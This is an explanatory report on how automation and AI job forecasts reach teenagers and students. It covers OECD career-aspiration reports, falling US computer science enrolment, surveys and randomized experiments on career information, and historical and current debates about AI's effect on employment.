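Forecasts usually reach teenagers through schools, careers websites and the news. In January 2020 the OECD used automation scores to judge teenagers' career plans, but it left the scores out of its next report on the subject five years later. American students heard for years that they should learn to code, and many are now leaving computer science.

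### How the OECD scored teenagers' plans

The OECD's PISA study, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, also asks them what job they expect to have at about 30. In 2018 more than half a million students took part, in 79 countries and economies. Mann, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Teenagers’ Career Aspirations and the Future of Work*, looked at how likely machines were to take over the jobs they named. The report is better known as *Dream Jobs?*

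FutureFit AI, a Canadian company, calculated risk scores for the jobs teenagers expected to have, using data from the survey of adult workers that Nedelkoska and Quintini had used for their 14% estimate. The 15-year-olds had no job tasks to report, so each could only get the score of the occupation they named. The estimate for teenagers therefore lost the main advantage of the task-based method.

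Mann and colleagues reported that, on average across OECD countries, 39% of the jobs teenagers named could be automated within 10 to 15 years. The figure was about 35% in Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom, and more than 45% in Germany, Greece, Japan, Lithuania and Slovakia. It was higher for boys (41%) than for girls (38%), and higher for the least advantaged quarter of students (41%) than for the most advantaged (37%). They also used the forecasts to give career advice, writing that Valentina, a 14-year-old in Mexico who wanted to be a chef, should research her goal with some care because 39% of cookery jobs might be automated by the time she was 30.

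The timescale was new, since Nedelkoska and Quintini had not put a date on their estimate. The 39% also seems to be an average risk score, not a share of jobs, because the charts that break it down show the average risk of the jobs students named. That average could be 39% without any job reaching the 70% cut-off for high risk. The median job in the 2018 study had a risk of 48%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that teenagers were aiming for somewhat safer jobs than adults had.

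Mann and colleagues said that the most popular careers, including the health professions, tended to be at low risk of automation. But *Teens dream of jobs with no future* (2020), an article from the German public broadcaster DW, reported that the vast majority of 15-year-olds pictured themselves in professions that might disappear or change radically by the time they were 30, and gave doctors, teachers and police officers as examples.

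### The OECD's safe jobs in 2026

Besides health, Mann and colleagues counted social, cultural and legal professions as low-risk. They also published short lists of "jobs with a future" and "jobs of the past" for the United States and Canada, limited to jobs that people can usually enter without a bachelor's degree. The lists combined the risk scores with official employment projections. These are some of the entries:

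| Job | List | Automation risk | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and occupational therapy assistants (US) | Future | 42% | +27% to +33% |
| Computer user support specialists (US) | Future | 38% | +10.6% |
| Nurse aides (Canada) | Future | 31% | +24.5% |
| Travel agents (US) | Past | 41% | −5.7% |
| Bookkeeping clerks (US) | Past | 51% | −3.9% |
| Customer service staff in banks (Canada) | Past | 50% | −5.9% |
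| Aircraft and railway mechanics (Canada) | Past | 51% | −4.1% |

The risk scores barely differ between the two lists. Travel agents had a slightly lower risk than therapy assistants, so they must be on different lists because of the official projections.

The care jobs still look like a good choice in 2026. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) lists nurses' aides among the jobs least exposed to AI, and BLS expects healthcare support to grow faster than any other broad group. Customer service is among the most exposed, and BLS expects it to shrink. Computer user support looks less safe than it did, because much of the work is explaining how to fix things, which chatbots do well.

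The Canadian aircraft mechanics are the most doubtful entry, because Yoder also lists maintenance and repair among the least exposed work. They earned a median of $67,596 in 2016, more than any of the three Canadian jobs with a future. The job may still shrink for other reasons, but the automation score was a weak reason for a 15-year-old to give up the idea of repairing aircraft.

The number of radiologists has kept growing, while the number of translators has not. The outlook is also better for lawyers than for paralegals.

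The students who were 15 in 2018 are now about 23, in the age group whose employment in exposed American jobs has fallen by 11% since late 2022. They had little warning of this from the 2020 scores. The forecast for the whole period cannot be checked until some time between 2030 and 2035.

### What the OECD kept in 2025

The OECD's *The State of Global Teenage Career Preparation* (2025) uses answers from 690,000 students in 81 countries who took part in PISA 2022. It contains no automation scores and no lists of future and past jobs, and it mentions automation risk only in reference to the 2020 report. It names AI as one source of instability in the labour market, along with the pandemic, inflation and climate change. The OECD does not explain why it dropped the scores.

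It kept the measures that don't depend on a forecast. The first is how many students want the same few jobs. In 2022, 50% of girls and 44% of boys who named a job chose one of the ten most popular for their sex, up from 44.5% and 37.1% in 2000. The second is whether students' education plans match the jobs they expect. About one in five expected to do a job that usually requires a university education but did not expect to complete one. The third is how much guidance they get. By age 15, only 45% had visited a workplace or shadowed someone at work, and 35% had been to a job fair.

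The most prominent finding in 2025 was that 39% of students were uncertain about their careers. The OECD counts students as uncertain if they name no job or give an answer too vague to classify. In *Young people’s career expectations aren’t meeting labour-market realities*, Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, calls this a crisis and argues that young people who cannot picture their future put less effort into the present.

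In 15 of the 19 studies in an OECD review, teenagers who were uncertain about their careers later had worse jobs or less work. The studies follow people into adulthood and allow for factors such as school results and family background, but they cannot rule out other differences between teenagers with and without a plan. It is also not obvious that a 15-year-old in 2025 should know what she will be doing in 2040. The OECD accepts that students may have several jobs in mind or change their plans, but argues that the important thing is to start exploring.

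The 2020 report listed jobs with a future, while the 2025 report lists four fields that are short of staff: health care, information technology, the skilled trades and teaching. Shortages are easier to measure than automation risk, but they can end before a student finishes training. American enrolment in computer science fell sharply in the autumn after the 2025 report was published.

### Percentages on websites

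The OECD reports that by age 15, 76% of students had used the internet to research careers and 55% had spoken to a career adviser. It adds that very little research has examined the quality of online guidance.

Some websites give each job title a percentage risk, as a 2015 BBC tool did using the 2013 Oxford scores. A reader could easily mistake a 90% score for the chance of losing that job, when it is only the chance that machines could do it. A single number also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree.

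A 15-year-old who chose a career from those scores in 2015 would have picked software, with about a 4% risk of automation, over roofing, with 90%. She would be 26 now. Software was a good choice for most of that time, but programming has since become one of the things AI does best.

### The advice to learn to code

Computer science became the most sought-after degree in the United States after the 2007–09 recession, when student debt was rising and families wanted a degree that led to a well-paid job. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how colleges hired staff and put up buildings to meet the demand. Neumont University in Salt Lake City renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017, then returned to its old name in 2025.

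| Autumn | Students in four-year computer science degrees |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 148,886 |
| 2024 | 232,539 |
| 2025 | 206,442 |

The decline continued in autumn 2026, when enrolment in computer and information science at four-year colleges fell by another 12.4%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Much of the growth from the boom years has been lost, but if that percentage applies to the 2025 figure, about 181,000 students remain, still about a fifth more than in 2018.

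Damia Sargent, who enjoyed programming at school, was among those who followed the advice. She started at Neumont in 2023 and graduated in 2026. MarketWatch reports that she has $96,000 of student debt and works as a fast-food cashier while looking for a job as a web developer. About half of the students who started with her had dropped out within three quarters. The head of a charity that trains low-paid workers for technology jobs told MarketWatch that young people had been told for years that coding was the safest choice, and that the advice "has expired".

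Figures for all graduates are less bleak but still not good. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, reports Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures based on 2024 data for graduates aged 22 to 27. Unemployment was 7% among computer science graduates, the fifth-highest of 73 subjects, and 7.9% among anthropology graduates, the highest. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* puts the rate for recent graduates in all subjects at about 5.7% in early 2026.

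Unemployment rates alone give an incomplete comparison, because many graduates work in jobs that don't usually require a degree. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a site run by a Mexican university, reports that fewer than 20% of graduates in computing subjects are in such jobs, compared with more than 50% in anthropology and the fine arts. Combined with the unemployment rates, these figures imply that nearly three quarters or more of young computer science graduates have a graduate-level job, compared with fewer than half of anthropology graduates. Computer science is no longer a nearly certain route to a good job, but its graduates still do better than most.

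It is not clear that AI is to blame. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that hiring is weak across industries, and that the information sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates. According to The Daily Upside, researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train beginners. If they are right, a student who avoids computing because of AI may face the same problem in other office jobs.

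The coding advice also had a flaw common to all popular career advice. Students choose a subject based on the current jobs market, but they enter a different one four years later, along with everyone else who made the same choice. Neumont's chief executive, who has a financial interest in recruiting students, now predicts that falling enrolment could lead to a shortage of qualified graduates. A professor at Carleton College told MarketWatch (2026) that enrolment also collapsed and recovered around the dot-com bubble of the early 2000s.

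### What students told Gallup

Gallup, the polling company, and Lumina, an education foundation, surveyed 3,801 American college students aged 18 to 59 in October 2025. According to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of bachelor's degree students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. News reports often pair this with the 16% who had already changed their major, but that figure covers all the students surveyed.

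| | Thought about changing at least a fair amount | Had already changed because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree students | 42% | 13% |
| Associate degree students (usually two years) | 56% | 19% |
| All students | 47% | 16% |

Men were more likely than women to have changed majors, by 21% to 12%. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 70% of technology students had thought about changing, compared with 54% in business and the humanities and 52% in engineering. The figure was highest among vocational students, at 71%, which is surprising because much of the current advice is to leave office careers for practical ones.

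Gallup recruited the poll's respondents from an online panel that anyone can join, so they may differ from other students. Students often change subject for several reasons at once, and asking about AI may lead them to overstate its influence. Most importantly, Gallup did not ask which subjects the students had left or chosen.

Students trying to avoid AI have disagreed about which fields are safe, including marketing. Josephine Timperman, a student in Ohio, told the Associated Press that she had switched from business analytics to marketing because she thought AI could not replace relationships and critical thinking (*College students are changing course in search of 'AI-proof' majors*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Keon Davis, whom Yoder interviewed, studied marketing in Wisconsin but became a primary school teacher after seeing AI do the tasks he had been given in his summer internship.

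Advisers don't know which jobs are safe either. A data science student in Virginia told the same reporters that some advisers thought data scientists would be safe because they build AI, but that the job news kept suggesting otherwise. She was considering switching to studio art, reasoning that if she was going to be unemployed, she might as well do something she loved. Judging by underemployment figures, the switch would probably make it harder for her to get a graduate-level job.

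### Why enrolment in exposed degrees still rose

If AI is driving students away from exposed work, enrolment in exposed degrees should fall. Eckhardt and Goldschlag tested this for the Economic Innovation Group. They counted a degree as exposed if the occupations its young graduates entered between 2009 and 2019 mostly had high exposure scores in 2023. They then sorted 39 groups of degrees into five equal bands by exposure and followed enrolment in each band.

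Enrolment in the most exposed fifth was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, and it rose slightly between 2024 and 2025. Yet enrolment in computer science, one of the most exposed degrees, fell by 8% in that last year. (The fall was 11% among four-year students alone.) Both can be true because computer science is only one degree in the band, and engineering and business, which are also highly exposed, grew. An invented example shows how this works:

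| Students | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 100 | 92 | −8% |
| Other highly exposed degrees | 500 | 515 | +3% |
| All highly exposed degrees | 600 | 607 | +1% |

The result also fits the Gallup poll. A student who leaves computer science for engineering because of AI has moved from one exposed degree to another. Others may be moving towards AI, since 14% of bachelor's students told Gallup that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling in college.

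Students probably don't consult exposure scores. They hear about layoffs at technology companies and software that writes code, both of which relate to computer science. They may also care about pay, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that graduates with the most exposed degrees earn the most. Across all degrees, the more exposed ones grew somewhat more slowly between 2024 and 2025, but the pattern was just weak enough that chance could explain it.

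Eckhardt and Goldschlag doubted that the next year's figures would show a move away from exposed degrees. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's highlights for autumn 2026 show a steeper fall in computing and a 6.2% rise in health subjects at four-year colleges. They include no figures for engineering or business, so it is unclear from them whether growth there still makes up for the losses in computing.

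Counting degrees also misses students who learn about AI without making it their main subject. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes a psychology student taking a minor in AI, and Northwestern University's computer science department, which is hiring three more professors although it has fewer new students of its own. At Williams College in Massachusetts, by contrast, enrollments in computer science courses fell from 881 in 2024 to 645 in 2026, mostly because fewer students took the introductory ones, according to MarketWatch.

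### Moving to hands-on work

Some young people are leaving office careers. Yoder reports that enrolment in Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, rose 43% between 2022 and 2025. Applications to another teacher training programme rose 30% in 2026, and its chief executive says many applicants feared AI would take their previous jobs. The number of registered apprentices aged 24 or under rose 20% between 2022 and 2024.

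Nobody knows how much of this is due to AI. Yoder found little research on how many people are retraining because of it. Apprenticeships rose when few firms were using AI seriously, and the rise has other causes, such as the construction of data centres, solar plants and housing, and the retirement of older tradespeople.

These moves have costs. On average, graduates with less exposed degrees earn less, and some of the jobs that look safest pay poorly. In the OECD's 2020 tables, Canadian nurse aides earned a median of $40,715, compared with $55,290 for computer support technicians. Students who change course halfway through a degree may also have to pay for extra study.

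Workers in the trades also face ordinary economic risk, since construction depends heavily on interest rates. A student who trains as an electrician because of the data centre boom is betting that the demand will last, much as students who chose computer science in 2021 did. A job is not safe just because a language model cannot do it, as the 42% fall in the number of roofers' helpers shows.

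## What experiments show about giving young people job forecasts

Researchers can measure how much forecasts affect young people's choices by deciding at random who sees one. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the forecast or from chance. Enrolment figures cannot isolate this effect, because students also hear about layoffs, pay and their friends' experiences. The largest experiment of this kind with teenagers took place in Dutch schools, though its forecasts covered job openings, not automation.

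### What Dutch pupils believed about jobs they liked

De Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026), in *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, report on 28,186 pupils aged 13 to 16 at 243 schools, who took part between 2018 and 2020. All were in the pre-vocational track, which takes about half of Dutch secondary pupils and mostly leads to training for a specific occupation. The experiment was part of Qompas, a careers program the schools already used:

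1. Each pupil answered 90 questions, and the program suggested 20 of its 353 occupations.
2. The pupil picked five, ranked them, and guessed the hourly wage and job opportunities in each. The scale for job opportunities had five steps, from "very poor" to "very good".
3. In about a third of the schools, pupils then saw the forecast job opportunities for their five occupations. In another third they also saw the median wage. The remaining schools were a control group, whose pupils saw neither.
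4. Everyone watched a short video about work in general and could then change their guesses and ranking.

The forecasts came from a labour market research centre at Maastricht University, which compares how many people it expects to look for work in an occupation with the demand it expects for them. The wages were what workers had earned in 2016.

Pupils overestimated both, most of all for their favourite occupation. Some of the overestimate may come from the scale, since pupils can disagree with the researchers about what counts as "good". Looking at how pupils ranked the occupations avoids that problem. When two occupations had different forecasts, pupils put them in the right order 30% of the time, put them in the wrong order 26%, and rated them the same 44%. When they rated one higher than the other, they were right about 54% of the time, little better than chance.

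"Right" here means agreeing with the forecast. The wages were measurements, but nobody yet knew what the job opportunities would be.

### How the information changed their choices

Pupils spent only about 14 extra seconds looking at the job opportunities, or 24 seconds if they also saw wages. Their guesses immediately became more accurate, mainly because they corrected overestimates. In a survey up to seven months afterwards, pupils who had seen the information in their final school year still knew more about job opportunities, but no more about wages. The survey got only 355 usable responses, so it is weak evidence on how long the effect lasts.

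Few pupils immediately changed their favourite occupation. In the control group 5.7% did, compared with up to 7.9% of those who saw the information. Those who switched after seeing it tended to choose occupations with better prospects.

An earlier draft by de Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2024) reported mixed effects on what pupils went on to study. Those who saw the information were somewhat more likely to choose vocational training over general education, which was odd, because most of them had just learned that vocational jobs were worse than they thought. They were no more or less likely overall to train for their original favourite. The 2026 version has up to seven years of education records, and the shift towards vocational training has disappeared. It has a clearer result on which programmes pupils chose:

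| Compared with the control group | First programme chosen | Programme completed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast job opportunities | up to 2.4% better | up to 3.1% better |
| Average hourly wage | up to 1.4% higher | about 1% higher (could be chance) |

The wage gain is about €0.19 to €0.24 an hour, or roughly €400 a year for a full-time worker. That is small, but the program cost only €2.13 per pupil. Most of the change came from pupils choosing a more promising occupation within a sector they would probably have entered anyway. The effect was largest for pupils in the second-to-last year of school.

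These results have several limitations. Because of a programming error, some control pupils also saw forecasts, so the researchers had to exclude everyone whose five occupations all had mediocre or poor prospects. These pupils made up 38% of the total and may have been the ones who most needed the information. The researchers could match education records for only about half of the remaining pupils, and about half of those matched had completed vocational training by 2025. The result for completed programmes is only borderline significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

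Another surprise is that the effect on the programmes pupils chose was about three times as large as the effect on their favourite occupations minutes after they saw the information. De Koning and colleagues suggest that the information prompted some pupils to look into other jobs later. This is plausible, because only 28% of those who started vocational training chose a programme linked to one of their original five occupations.

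### When the forecast is wrong

The table measures job opportunities with the same forecasts that the pupils saw. It therefore shows that pupils followed the forecasts, not that they found work more easily. If the forecasts were wrong, the experiment would have moved pupils towards worse prospects and produced the same results.

The average shift was 0.07 to 0.08 of a step on the five-step scale, equivalent to seven or eight pupils in every hundred moving up one full step. A mistaken forecast on a national platform moves pupils at every school in the same direction, whereas a careers teacher's mistake affects one school, and other teachers' mistakes may offset it.

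The Dutch forecasts also ended too early. They ran to 2022, but a pupil who took part in the second year of school in 2019–20 would only have started vocational training in the summer of 2022, so the forecasts did not cover the years when she would be looking for work.

A correct forecast can also become wrong if many people follow it. Suppose an occupation will have 1,000 openings and 800 newly trained workers, so a platform rates its prospects as good. If the rating attracts another 300 pupils, there will be 1,100 people for 1,000 openings. The experiment was too small to cause this, but a platform that informed every pupil might.

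Forecasts can still help pupils if they are more accurate than the pupils' own guesses. The official American projections for 2010–19 accounted for about a quarter of the differences between occupations, which is probably better than the Dutch pupils would have done. The case for giving pupils automation scores is much weaker, since the 2013 Oxford scores accounted for only 2.4% of the differences in one test.

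Other experiments have had smaller effects. According to de Koning and colleagues, most studies that gave students information about graduate earnings in each subject found modest changes in enrolment, or none. In one study, students became more likely to choose a subject after receiving information about it, whatever that information was. Warning pupils about a field may therefore also encourage them to choose it.

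### Pay is a small part of the choice

Ersoy and Speer (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, tested which facts about a degree matter to students. They asked first-year students at Loyola Marymount, a selective private university in Los Angeles, how likely they were to graduate in each of eight groups of subjects. The students then saw seven sets of facts in random order, on topics such as pay, employment, course difficulty and the share of women among students and staff, and answered the question again after each set.

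Students changed their plans when they learned about employment prospects, the number of credits a degree required, the share of women among its students, and how flexible the work would be later, but not when they learned about earnings. Only women with weaker academic records moved away from subjects that turned out to be harder than they had thought. About a third of the students were already certain of their subject, and the information generally did not sway them. Ersoy and Speer conclude that this kind of information will probably work better before students reach college.

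The students only stated intentions, and because they answered the same question up to ten times, some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But the result fits the Dutch finding that pupils remembered job opportunities for longer than wages. Young people seem to care whether they will find work, which is what job forecasts are meant to predict. A student who learns that a subject has good prospects may still avoid it for other reasons, such as its difficulty.

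### Most graduates don't do their degree's typical job

Job forecasts describe occupations, but many students choose a subject first. In *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, Conlon and Patel (2023) compared the careers American first-year students expected with the jobs graduates in the same subjects held.

| Subject | Typical job | Students who expect it | Graduates who do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Artist | 65% | 17% |
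| Psychology | Counsellor | 62% | 21% |
| Communications and journalism | Writer or journalist | 42% | 4% |

Students at Ohio State University made the same mistake when Conlon and Patel asked about other people, overestimating the share of journalism graduates who become journalists by 43 percentage points. Overconfidence about their own prospects therefore doesn't explain the gap. Few students expected to end up in business or teaching, although many graduates do.

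A student who gives up a journalism degree because AI can write news stories is therefore reacting to a forecast about a job that 4% of graduates have. A forecast for psychology's typical job is not much more useful, because about four in five psychology graduates do something else. The Dutch pupils had less of this problem because their training usually led to one occupation. A forecast about electricians is more directly useful to an apprentice electrician than one about historians is to a history student.

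Conlon and Patel then gave some students the true figures. On average, these students moved away from the subject they had planned to study. The effect was largest, at about seven percentage points, among those who had exaggerated their chances in subjects where the typical job is rare and the alternatives pay badly. The figures may also have affected the courses students took over the next two semesters, but the evidence for that is weaker. Students gave the figures only limited weight when judging their own chances, perhaps because each expected to be an exception.

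### Showing young people an automation risk

Few experiments have tested automation forecasts themselves. *Automation Risk Affects Young Adults Occupational Preferences* (Rundström, 2024), a master's thesis at Lund University in Sweden, used percentages from the website Will Robots Take My Job. The plan, registered as *Automation Risk From AI Affects Young Adults Occupation Choice* (2024), was to survey about 600 Americans aged 18 to 20 online and pay them $1.20 each. Half would read a short text about AI and see the website's risk percentages for teachers, nurses, economists and office clerks.

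After seeing the percentages, participants expected economists and office clerks to have lower pay, lower status and less security. They also said they were less likely to become office clerks, but not less likely to become economists, teachers or nurses. For economists, this may be because few people of that age plan to become one, so the number had little room to fall. The survey recorded what people said just after reading the figures, so it cannot show whether anyone later chose a different course.

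The result for economists is worrying because their exposure ratings depend heavily on which AI model produces them. Rundström's participants saw one figure, and it changed how they viewed the job.

In *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) measured how much automation risk matters to teenagers. They asked 7,285 Swiss adolescents, aged about 15, to choose between pairs of invented training programmes. The programmes differed in pay, the share of work done with generative AI, whether employers encouraged further training, and automation risk, defined as the chance that machines would replace the whole occupation within five years. On average, the teenagers wanted 853 Swiss francs more a month, or about 12% of a typical salary, to accept a risk 20 percentage points higher. Girls wanted a larger increase in pay than boys did.

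They minded AI itself much less. The same increase in the share of work done with AI was worth only 113 francs, or 1.6%. When the risk of replacement stayed the same, they were on average willing to accept lower pay to use AI more, although girls were willing only if the job also offered further training. Teenagers therefore react mainly to the risk of being replaced, and may take "highly exposed" to mean that a job will disappear.

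The choices were hypothetical, and each came with an exact risk of 10%, 30% or 50%, which no forecaster can supply for a real apprenticeship. But Swiss teenagers make this kind of decision at about that age, and Gschwendt and colleagues cite a study in which these teenagers searched less for occupations exposed to generative AI after ChatGPT's release.

### Trials now under way

Several research teams are testing how young people respond to information about AI and jobs. None of the trials below had published results by early December 2026.

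| Trial | Participants | What researchers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, June to December 2026 | People over 18 who are finishing school or left in the past three years | A hopeful or gloomy account of AI and jobs, and AI exposure figures for two fields |
| A US state university, from April 2026 | About 3,000 undergraduates | A chart and chatbot about AI exposure, or versions without AI content |
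| China, June and July 2026 | About 1,500 high school students in 40 classrooms | A text about AI and future work, or general advice on choosing a degree |
| Switzerland, January to September 2026 | About 2,750 to 4,950 adolescents on an apprenticeship website | Descriptions of invented apprenticeships |

The Danish trial in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) has the most informative design. Every participant reads a general account saying either that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities or that it may worsen them. Half also see, for each of two fields they are considering, the share of tasks AI can already do by itself. In the researchers' example, someone choosing between gardening and economics might learn that gardening is less exposed than she thought. Both the account and the figures are assigned at random, so the researchers can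 separate their effects. If the account alone changes people's plans, the tone of a careers lesson could matter as much as its data. The researchers also hope to link participants' answers to their actual applications and enrolment.

The American trial, described in *Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026), gives two groups nearly the same tasks. One group explores a chart that ranks occupations by AI exposure, and the other explores a chart of the same occupations sorted by first letter. Both groups also talk to a chatbot, but only one group's chatbot discusses AI. The trial is due to run until 2036 and will follow the students' courses, degrees and first jobs, so it could test whether the information left them better off, which the Dutch study could not. By then the chart, which uses research from 2025, will be long out of date, as will any advice that students receive today.

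Participants in the Chinese and Swiss trials are the closest in age to the students in most careers lessons. In the Chinese trial, Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, will measure anxiety about AI as well as changes in intended degrees. That matters because a warning could frighten students without helping them choose. In the Swiss trial, Backes-Gellner, Palffy and Theiler (2026), in *Information intervention on „AI use in occupations“ and occupational interest*, ask adolescents whether they would apply for an apprenticeship and whether they want to read more about the occupation. Both trials measure only immediate reactions.

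### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The Dutch pupils saw a single word for each occupation's prospects, with no sign that it might be wrong. Forecasters often leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People who read about the uncertainty saw the figure as less certain, but they trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Trust fell mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and a numerical range reduced it little.

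Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with Covid-19 figures in a survey of more than 10,000 people in several countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source, while saying vaguely that the number was uncertain tended to lower both. The effect of a range was similarly small for estimates of future figures, which are closer to job forecasts.

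This evidence suggests that a careers website would lose little of its readers' trust by replacing "5% decline" with a range, but might lose more by adding that "the future is uncertain". Neither study tested teenagers or looked at career choices, and readers who trust a range may still ignore it.

A range is also harder to give for automation than for a survey statistic. The estimates of 9%, 14% and 47% differ because the researchers used different methods, so a range calculated from any one method would be far too narrow. A range that covered all three would still leave out outcomes that none of the researchers considered.

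### Work experience and career conversations

The OECD bases its advice to schools largely on studies that follow the same people from their teens into adulthood. Its 2021 working paper *Indicators of teenage career readiness* used such data from eight countries to identify 11 signs that a teenager was preparing well for work. Some are activities, such as talking to someone about a job, visiting a workplace, attending a job fair, working part time or volunteering. Others concern attitudes, such as having a clear plan. Teenagers with these signs tended to have less unemployment, higher pay or more satisfying work as adults, though not every activity was linked to a better outcome in every country.

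Like the OECD's findings on career uncertainty, these results are correlations. A teenager who asks neighbours about their jobs is probably more curious and confident than one who doesn't, and may have better-connected neighbours. Those advantages would help her at 30 even if the conversations taught her nothing. The Dutch experiment avoided this problem by randomly selecting which schools gave pupils information. Researchers could test workplace visits the same way, by allocating places at random.

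These activities are useful even if forecasts are wrong. A pupil who spends a day in an accountant's office learns what accountants do now, including what they leave to AI. But the activities can mislead pupils. Conlon and Patel found evidence that students judge how likely a career is by how easily they can think of someone who has it, and that parents and other role models influence those judgements. A talk by a successful journalist could therefore lead pupils to overestimate their chances of becoming one. Inviting some journalism graduates who now do other jobs would give them a more accurate picture.

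## How far the past record applies to the next twenty years

Forecasts of job losses have mostly been too high or too early, so teenagers have good reason to distrust any single percentage or date. But the record is a much weaker reason to ignore current forecasts or expect the next twenty years to resemble the last twenty, because the earlier forecasts were based on technology that could do far less than AI can now.

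### The automation debate of the 1960s

People have feared that machines would take over mental work since at least the early 1960s. American unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, after a ten-month recession, and many people blamed machines. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) quotes a Time magazine article from that February, which warned that automation was removing factory jobs and beginning to remove office jobs too. President Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that machines now threatened office skills such as filing, checking and calculating, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013).

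Congress set up a commission in August 1964 to study the question. By the time it published *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966), unemployment had fallen to about 4%. The commission explained that unemployment rises unless output grows faster than the combined growth of output per hour and the labour force, less any fall in working hours. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew too slowly, by only 2.4% a year. From 1960 to 1965 it grew by about 4.6% a year, and unemployment fell. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and that weak demand had caused the high unemployment.

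The same report describes severe losses in particular occupations. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining lost 46% of its jobs in seven years. Many people who left farming without much education ended up poor in the cities. Although the alarm about total employment was wrong, someone who had chosen coal mining at 16 could still have lost their job.

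The episode is also a limited guide to the present. The commission considered only the following ten years and said it had not tried to deal with the distant future. Computers were also still rare, numbering about 16,000 in the mid-1960s according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). The alarm passed partly because the machines could do so little, so its passing is poor evidence about machines that can do much more.

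### The case for continuity

Economists who expect continuity mostly point to slow adoption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (forecasters with a record of high accuracy) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists who expected modest growth most often reasoned that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity.

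The 1966 commission had measured such delays. One of its studies followed 20 major innovations from the basic discovery to the first commercial product:

| Period | Years until someone saw a commercial use | Years to develop the product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

A second study found that it then took another 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation. The delays were long, but they had more than halved in two generations, so the record does not support assuming a fixed delay.

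AI adoption is still at an early stage by some measures. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines many people's predictions about American jobs, only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. One of its forecasters notes that photo-processing jobs took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made the work almost obsolete. The same forecaster expects new companies built around AI to push out older ones over several years. If that happens, workers at slow-moving firms will keep their jobs only until faster competitors take those firms' customers.

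Whether the past pattern continues also depends on growing demand and new tasks for people. Each earlier technology left people better than machines at some kinds of work, but AI might learn new tasks as quickly as firms invent them. In 2014, Conversable Economist accepted that current technology might be profoundly different from anything before it, but was wary of the claim because people in earlier periods also thought their own moment was unique. That is a fair reason to ask for strong evidence, but the 2014 argument does not cover what AI can do today.

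### The case for a break

Workers displaced by earlier automation could move into growing occupations. As farms and mines shed workers, white-collar jobs rose from 35% to 44% of American employment between 1947 and 1964. Language models can do or help with tasks in law, accounting, programming, design and customer service at the same time, so someone who loses one kind of office job may find related jobs shrinking too. This argument assumes that firms will replace people with AI wherever it can do their work. Employment data since 2022 show a pattern like this for workers in their early twenties, but hardly at all for those over 30.

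AI also improves faster than colleges can redesign courses. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. When a panel of experts answered a survey in April and May 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a score of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A four-year degree cannot keep up with changes this fast. But software is one of the things AI does best, so progress there may overstate progress in nursing or teaching.

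The heads of leading laboratories expect much more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon'*). Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years (澎湃新闻 2026, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, in Chinese). His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, at 50% by 2028. He expects full AGI three to six years after that (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, his timeline would put full AGI in the years when today's 15-year-olds are in their early twenties.

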